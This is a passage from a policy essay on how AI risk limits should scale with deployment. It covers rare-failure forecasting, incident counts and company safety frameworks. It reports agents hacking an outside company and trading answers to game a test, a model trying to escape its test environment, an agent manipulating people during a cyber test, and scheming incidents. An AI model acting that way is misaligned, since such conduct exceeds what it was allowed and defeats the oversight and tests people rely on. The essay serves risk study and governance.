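This cannot exceed q, however large n becomes. The next table compares two models. The first has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing an accident on every use. The second has a 1% chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, each use has a 1 in a billion chance of causing an accident.

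| Uses per day | Chance of an accident in a year: risk on every use | Chance of an accident in a year: possible hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 0.97% |
| 100 million | 3.6% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 31% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 97% | 1% |

Beyond about 10 million uses a day, extra use of the possibly flawed model adds almost nothing to the chance of an accident, but adding more models raises it a lot. If each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6% for ten models and 18% for twenty. To keep the total risk constant, each model's chance of a flaw, q, would have to fall as the number of models grows.

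But different models may share flaws, because developers use similar training data and methods and often build new versions on old ones. If all ten models had the same flaw or none did, the chance would stay at 1%.

An analyst who confuses the two kinds of risk can badly misjudge the chance of an accident. The possibly flawed model has an average accident chance of 1 in 100 billion per use. At a billion uses a day, treating those uses as independent would give a 97% chance of an accident in a year, but the true chance is 1%.

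The expected number of accidents, however, keeps rising with use. At a billion uses a day, a flawed model would cause 365 accidents a year, so the average over flawed and sound models is 3.65. More use therefore stops adding much to the risk only if the first accident is so bad that later ones add little to the harm, or if the developer withdraws the model after the first. Withdrawing it would cut the expected number from 3.65 to about 0.01. Withdrawing a fleet of identical reactors with a shared fault after the first accident has a similar effect.

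### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict from small tests how a model would behave at that larger scale.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones and colleagues give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows an unwanted behaviour. A query that doesn't produce the behaviour in a single test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among n queries.

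The researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It suggests that, under fairly general conditions, −log P(n) follows a power law in n, where P(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log P(n) by the same factor. The researchers fit this power law to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

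For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast shrinks it by the same factor at each step:

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
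| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

In this invented example, the model looks safe in a test of 1,000 queries, but a million queries would probably include one that produces unsafe output about once in 340 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to the factor used. If the factor were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the rate would be 1 in 4,800.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

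To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Anthropic's model Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each one. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers then forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes only one calculation per query.

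The forecasts also cover the share of queries above a risk threshold and the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method assumes the risk scores follow a bell curve.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
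| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the errors varied widely. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

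The extreme value method erred in the unsafe direction less often, underestimating the risk of the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Forecasts were more accurate in two other tests. In one, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword, which cut the average error for the riskiest query to 0.17 powers of ten. In the other, they gave Claude 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 when no set of instructions in the test sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does as an agent.

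Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. A year at a billion queries a day is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000 queries. They think the trend extends that far, but generating enough queries to check this would have been too expensive. They also assumed that test and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Both assumptions are doubtful for the harms that matter most.

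### Measuring rare failures directly

Later researchers have tried to measure very small elicitation probabilities instead of using one sentence as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues first showed why a single answer is not enough. They put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass the training. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Phi-4 answered 1% of the requests harmfully and Llama-3.1-8B 1.6%. When each model answered every request 10,000 times, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 27% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 74%.

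Sampling 10,000 answers is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made the model unsafe by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give each such answer, the original's rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000. With this method, they could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

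In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion by training the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the failure more likely. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they needed only 128 samples per estimate once training was done. For the rarest events, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. But the largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has, and many of the events were simple, such as whether certain words appeared. Each estimate also applies only to one fixed input. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no extra training. It repeatedly shifts computing effort towards unfinished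 answers that seem to be heading for the failure.

The wording of a request can matter more than the choice of model. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the harmful requests, the chance that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one of them rose from 0.02% to 45%, even though the paraphrase was not designed as an attack. So, unlike a pump's failure rate, p is not a fixed property of the model.

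None of these methods can yet confirm a severe accident rate of 1 in a trillion uses. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from experience would take 3 trillion uses without a severe accident. At a billion uses a day, that would take about eight years, and developers replace their models much sooner.

### Where the simple count breaks down

All copies of a model have the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make the others fail too, as with identical reactors. The formula for independent uses does not account for this. Suppose the expected number of failures is still 0.365 a year, as in the first example, but they come in bursts of 1,000. The chance of any failure in a year falls from 31% to 0.04%, but a burst would be far worse than a single accident.

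Agents can also affect one another. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their results on a cybersecurity test, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios. OpenAI has called the incident the most severe it has seen. In a separate case, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Counting each agent as a separate trial leaves out these interactions. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, as it does for aircraft, though most agents never interact.

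The risk of misuse depends more on how many attackers there are and how often they try than on the total number of uses. A billion requests for recipes add almost no risk that someone will build a weapon, but one determined person can try thousands of wordings of a harmful request. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The attacker can then share the wording that worked, and it will probably work on every copy of the model until the developer blocks it. If the number of ordinary users doubled and the number of attackers stayed the same, the risk of misuse might hardly change.

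If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it, correct it or count its uses. The total risk then depends on every use for as long as people keep running the model. At 100 million uses a day and a 1 in a trillion chance of an accident per use, the chance of at least one accident is 3.6% over one year and 31% over ten.

Cheap models also let attackers make more attempts. In *CTO at NCSC Summary*, Whitehouse (2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about attackers who use agents with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access. The agents use common tools to exploit weaknesses that are not new, but they let attackers work faster and more persistently at low cost. This is close to the case of risk on every use, where p stays the same and n grows.

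Finally, a model can cause harm before it has any users. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing and involved an unreleased model. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent running on Claude tried to manipulate people during a cyber test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. A limit based only on the number of public users would allow these models any amount of risk.

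### How fast is use growing?

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It added 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

The number of paying users grew faster than the number of weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users in February, and more than 100 million paying users in December. To offset the growth in use, a regulator would have to cut the limit per user by 25% if it counted weekly users, or by about 40% if it counted paying users, assuming the two figures for paying users are comparable.

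Neither figure measures how much work agents do. A subscriber might ask one question a week or keep several agents running all day. Agent-hours may be the best unit for measuring the risk of loss of control, but there seems to be no comparable public count of them.

### Do incident reports track use?

Incident reports are rising, but not in proportion to use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched the social network X for posted conversations with AI systems. They looked for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its users or developers do not want, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions.

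The researchers collected 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. One language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, and a more capable one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5. None scored 9, and the only one that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Most of the harm was minor or easy to undo.

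Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become worse, people were using agents more, or users had started posting better evidence.

Later incident counts fluctuate too much for changes in use to explain them. The think tank's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Its count for 2026 so far was 1,664. If that covers January to July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each, June was about a third below that average, and July was nearly double June. ChatGPT's audience grew by only about a ninth between February and the end of July, when BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI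 says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) appeared.

The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, has grown more slowly. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025, or about 34 a month (Atherton, 2025). By September 2026 its entry numbers had reached at least 1,697 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), which implies about 40 a month since October 2025. The database covers much more than failures of AI models. Entry 1,697, for example, concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman.

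METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, uses a narrower definition. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The counts differ more widely than those for air accidents:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | Problematic steps by OpenAI and Anthropic models, in tests and real use | Tens of thousands in recent months |
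| IT之家 | Loss-of-control incidents that the Observatory recorded | 1,664 in 2026, as of August |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming-related incidents posted on X | 698 in five months |
| AI Incident Database | Harms involving any kind of AI | At least 444 in about 11 months |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Agents clearly acting against users' intentions | 44 |

People who collect public reports cannot turn these counts into accident rates without knowing the number of uses. For their own tests, developers know both the number of incidents and the number of runs. Mills reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its restricted test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. That figure cannot be applied to ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the task so that the model could complete it only by escaping. But if a developer published its rate of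 incidents per agent-hour of ordinary use, with a fixed definition of an incident, outsiders could see whether its models were becoming safer as fast as their use was growing.

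## Should risk limits per AI model tighten as deployment grows?

Risk limits per model should tighten as deployment grows if the aim is to hold down total risk and models can fail independently of one another. But regulators have no numerical limit to tighten yet. The rules of the leading AI companies, California and the European Union describe dangerous capabilities or severe harms and the precautions these require, but none sets a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe.

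### What the current rules limit

Most company policies use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model with a thousand users can cross the same one as a model with a billion. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, eight of which have set conditions for halting development.

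OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a "High" capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, to its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's requirements therefore become stricter as models become more capable, but the framework sets no number for "sufficiently minimized" and does not tie it to how many people use the model.

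*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is revising this framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each step exposes more people to the model, but there is no further review when its public audience grows from a million to a billion.

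Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on capability levels. The company says it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a second kind, tracked capability levels, in some areas.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to taking use into account. It lists thresholds of "capability or usage", one of which applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross that threshold without becoming more capable if an organisation gave it more work and more access. Anthropic must also report on any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Neither rule includes a count of users or agents.

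Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. Between reports, it must publish a new analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. A tenfold rise in the use of an existing model would not require one, so the extra risk could go unexamined until the next regular report.

Company policies like these served as a foundation for several laws, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and sets no maximum probability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes market analyses and post-release monitoring among the evidence for its risk assessments, so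 growth in use can affect an assessment without changing any limit.

In the EU, user numbers can help decide which models face stricter rules. The European Commission may designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, it must consider the number of business users and end users, along with the model's capabilities and the computing power used in training. Designation brings duties such as testing and incident reporting, but it does not lower the permitted risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, under which they are expected to define tiers of systemic risk by capability. They may add estimates of risk, but the code does not prescribe a figure.

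### When each user or developer adds only a little

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individual users and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This works like a per-unit target without a number. Suppose a model raised each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by 1 in a trillion. That increase would be insignificant for one person, but a billion users would together add a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, and two billion would add 1 in 500.

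This calculation spreads the risk evenly, but misuse depends mainly on the number of would-be attackers. The wording still does not specify how small an increase in risk must be to count as insignificant when the number of would-be attackers also grows.

A similar problem arises between companies. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now commits only to measures it can take alone, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. It argues that the total risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful company stopped developing AI, the least careful ones would determine how fast the technology advances.

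Anthropic may justify a decision partly by marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what other companies' models already pose. But each company's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is large. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, an attacker could use any of them, and the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year. Removing one model would leave the attacker nine others, so each company could truthfully argue that its model adds almost nothing to the risk. Anthropic has some safeguards against this reasoning. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk is a major reason for deciding to proceed.

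### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for numerical limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A threshold might state that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They thought such risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, set capability thresholds accordingly, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should set the risk thresholds in the long run.

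The example limits the increase from each system, so it has the same weakness as a fixed target for each reactor. If each system may add 0.1 percentage points, ten systems may together add one percentage point.

The main company proposals since then still lack these numbers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, states its central claims in words. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies) that affects their behaviour everywhere, and calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low". Nobody can add one company's "low" to another's, or work out how much stricter "very unlikely" should be when five models become fifty. WENRA's "as far as reasonably achievable" caused the same difficulty for reactors.

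In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He objects to picturing AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since the chance depends on how carefully developers work. This is a good reason not to treat a model's risk as a constant, but it is compatible with a numerical limit, which is one way to make developers work more carefully.

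OpenAI has proposed that competing developers accept shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI left the exact thresholds open but suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity. This score measures how well a model predicts text and does not account for how many people use the model.

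In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The comparison overstates the rigour of nuclear safety cases, since nobody can confirm the calculated core damage frequencies. An AI safety case could be useful in the same limited way as a reactor's, with good evidence about individual safeguards and much weaker evidence about total risk.

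### Dividing a ceiling of 1 in 1,000

As an invented example, suppose governments accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that at least one frontier model would cause a severe accident. If the models' flaws were unrelated, each of five models could have a 1 in 5,000 chance, but each of fifty could have only a 1 in 50,000 chance. If the limit per model stayed at 1 in 5,000 as the number of models rose to fifty, the total chance would rise to about 1 in 100.

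Models may share flaws, however. Let x be the yearly risk from one model, s the share of that risk that comes from flaws common to all models, and N the number of models. The common part counts only once, and the rest adds up:

total risk = x × (s + (1 − s) × N)

Setting the total to 1 in 1,000 gives these limits:

| Share of each model's risk that is common to all | Limit per model with 5 models | Limit per model with 50 models | How much stricter |
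|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 times |
| Half | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 25,500 | 8.5 times |
| Nine tenths | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 5,900 | 4.2 times |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No change |

The risk limit per model can stay the same as deployment grows only if the models share all of their risk. If fifty models share nine tenths of it, the remaining tenth still adds up across them, and the limit needs to be about four times stricter.

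These limits control the chance of at least one accident in a year, but not how much harm it does. One flaw that made fifty models fail together could do far more harm than a flaw in a single model. If a regulator wanted to limit expected harm, and harm grew in proportion to the number of models that failed, each model would again need a limit of 1 in 50,000. Shared flaws justify a looser limit only if developers would withdraw all the affected models after the first failure.

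Now suppose the risk comes from each use. If the five models handle 200 billion uses a year each, a yearly limit of 1 in 5,000 per model allows a risk of 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per use. If each model's use then rises tenfold, the same yearly limit allows only 1 in 10 quadrillion. A yearly limit per model therefore becomes stricter per use automatically as use of the model grows. It needs tightening only when the number of models grows, while a limit per use needs tightening only when total use grows.

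The choice also affects how fairly the limit treats different developers. Suppose one model handles 80% of the trillion uses and four others handle 5% each:

| How the ceiling is divided | Popular model: limit per use | Each smaller model: limit per use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly limits | 1 in 4 quadrillion | 1 in 250 trillion |
| In proportion to use | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

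If two models have equal yearly risk limits and one is used 16 times as much, that model has to be 16 times safer per use. Lundberg objected to punishing a successful aircraft design in this way. But equal yearly limits make more sense if the main danger is a hidden flaw, because extra use then adds little to the chance of an accident.

### Why the total matters

Much of the harm from a severe AI accident would fall on people who, like the households around Schiphol, never agreed to bear the risk. Anthropic defines its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons by events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and a pandemic would also harm people who had never used an AI model.

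Supporters of wide deployment can answer that people who don't use AI also benefit from it, through new medicines or safer software. This weakens the argument from consent, but developers still need to compare total benefits with total risks. Anthropic already promises to make that comparison in its Risk Reports. A developer that counts the benefits from a billion users should also count the risks from all of them.

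Growth also makes some safeguards better value, because they cost about the same for a million users as for a billion, like the one-off cost of designing a reactor. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, every copy refuses them. If the developer finds and blocks a jailbreak (a wording that gets around the safeguards), all users of the hosted model are safer at once.

Other safeguards have to run on every use. Anthropic's 2024 plans for stronger protection included classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests and answers as they pass, followed by slower monitoring of the completed answers. Both need more computing power as use grows. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Growth does not make such monitoring cheaper per use. The economic argument therefore supports some tightening, but not necessarily a limit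 that falls in proportion to the number of models or uses.

### Can developers measure risks this small?

Company assessments are far too imprecise to show whether a model meets a risk limit of 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024, it had admitted that it did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its policy, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

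If a risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000 might have a true risk anywhere from 1 in 167 to 1 in 150,000. That is too uncertain to support a limit this precise, and estimates of loss-of-control risk would probably be even less certain. Developers could respond to a tenfold tighter limit simply by adjusting their assumptions until the estimate fell below it.

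Supporters of numerical limits can point out that reactor designers could not confirm their figures either, yet a stricter target may still have led to safer designs. Uncertainty is also a poor reason to ignore scale, because wider deployment is riskier if a model might be far more dangerous than its developer believes.

This reply depends on whether a number would help developers choose what to improve, as risk assessments help reactor designers. AI developers can do something similar for harmful answers, because researchers can now estimate how often a model gives some rare outputs. They have no comparable breakdown for loss of control. A company told to make loss of control ten times less likely could run more tests and add more monitoring, but it could not show that these had reduced the risk by a factor of ten rather than two. A numerical limit is therefore much easier to defend for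 specific kinds of misuse than for loss of control.

### Competition and use elsewhere

A ceiling on total risk would favour companies that already have models in use. If five models each use their full share of 1 in 5,000, a sixth can enter only if all six meet 1 in 6,000 or the others give up part of their allowance. Established companies would have an incentive to claim no room was left. They could also afford safety work that a new competitor could not.

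Exempting small companies would not fully solve the problem, because 45 exempt models with a risk of 1 in 5,000 each would together carry nine times the total risk the ceiling allows. If these models were much less capable, though, their risks would be lower, and a capability threshold could determine which models need a share of the ceiling. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must provide safety arguments and to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

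A regulator could avoid constantly renegotiating the limit by planning for growth, as EUROCONTROL did when it divided its total allowance for accidents by the traffic it expected in 2015. A regulator that expected 20 models in three years could set the limit per model at 1 in 20,000 from the start. New companies would then know the limit in advance, and existing ones could not use up the whole allowance. The regulator would need a new forecast after three years.

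Strict limits might also lead users to switch to riskier models from companies or countries without such limits, much as higher air fares can lead travellers to drive instead. Attackers would probably switch first, since they gain most from weak safeguards. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

This is a strong objection to a limit that one company or country adopts alone. It applies less to a rule that covers all the leading developers, which is what Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for. It also applies to any costly safety rule, including the capability thresholds that both companies support, so it doesn't show that limits should stay the same as deployment grows.

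### Does wide use help defenders?

Wide use may reduce some risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can help defenders find and fix security flaws on a previously impossible scale. The company thinks defenders have a temporary advantage, which it calls a "defender's window", and wants governments to help them get advanced AI. A limit that tightened with every new user could slow their access and give attackers with other models more time.

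But defence depends more on who has access than on how many people do. If the maintainers of the most widely used software fix its flaws, everyone who runs it benefits, including people who never use an AI model. A developer could give these maintainers a new model months before the public and get much of the defensive benefit with a small fraction of the use. OpenAI itself proposes that defenders fix weaknesses *before* offensive capabilities become widely available, which supports giving defenders access first more than it supports unlimited release.

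Early access for selected defenders can miss some organisations. A hospital or a small town may have old software and nobody qualified to apply for the programme. Even when a large company publishes a fix, somebody has to install it. These organisations might benefit only once the technology is cheap and common. So the defensive case for wide use is stronger when attackers can already get a model's dangerous capabilities elsewhere than when the model would give them new ones.

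### Controlling the release instead

Developers can control scale by releasing a model in stages. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that causes a severe accident once in a billion uses and a minor warning incident once in a million. After 30 days at a million uses a day, the developer would expect about 30 warning incidents, and the chance of a severe accident would be about 3%. If the developer instead released the model to everyone at a billion uses a day, it would expect one severe accident a day.

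Staged release works only for flaws that produce warning signs at a small scale, and only if somebody recognises those signs. A model might behave differently in situations that are rare during the trial, or when thousands of agents interact. Anthropic says in its August report that its analysis may underestimate how hard it is to find misalignment confined to particular contexts, and how much harm it could do. Staged release also delays access for people who would benefit from the model.

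Limits on access are a more targeted version of the same idea. Anthropic's 2024 plans included vetting organisations that needed looser safeguards for legitimate work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company went further at the end of November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Keeping out a few hundred likely attackers reduces misuse far more than keeping out a few hundred million ordinary users. Vetting does much less to prevent loss of control, since a trusted customer's agents can fail like anyone else's.

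A third possibility is a legal cap on total risk, like Schiphol's. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a useful starting point because they cover all of a company's public models, so a company would gain nothing by splitting one model into several. A regulator could then add up the companies' totals, but only if companies expressed their risks as numbers and calculated them in the same way. Unlike Schiphol's formula, an AI cap would need to give credit for better safeguards, but the result would then depend on each developer's opinion of its own safeguards unless outsiders checked it.

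Regulators can also respond to growth by asking for better evidence instead of a lower number. The thresholds below are invented:

| Weekly users | What the developer must do before the model grows further |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | Run its own tests and publish the results |
| 1 million to 100 million | Let outside evaluators repeat the main tests, and publish incident rates |
| More than 100 million | Submit a full safety case to outside reviewers, and demonstrate that it can withdraw the model quickly |

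The EU does a simple version of this by using user numbers to help decide which models face extra duties. Anthropic's policy requires it to seek outside review when a Risk Report covers models past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Adding widespread use as another trigger would be a small change.

Although better evidence would not prove that a model met a limit of 1 in 50,000, it could reveal a model whose true risk was closer to 1 in 100. An error of that size matters much more to the total risk than the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. If one of fifty models had a true risk of 1 in 100, that model alone would carry ten times the risk allowed by the combined ceiling for all fifty.

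The rule that triggers a review of a model's risk limits should count agent-hours, both inside and outside the company, as well as public users. Anthropic considers misaligned models more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company, where they may help build and test their successors, than through use by outside customers. A research model with no public users might run for millions of agent-hours a week, and counting those hours would bring it under review before its release.
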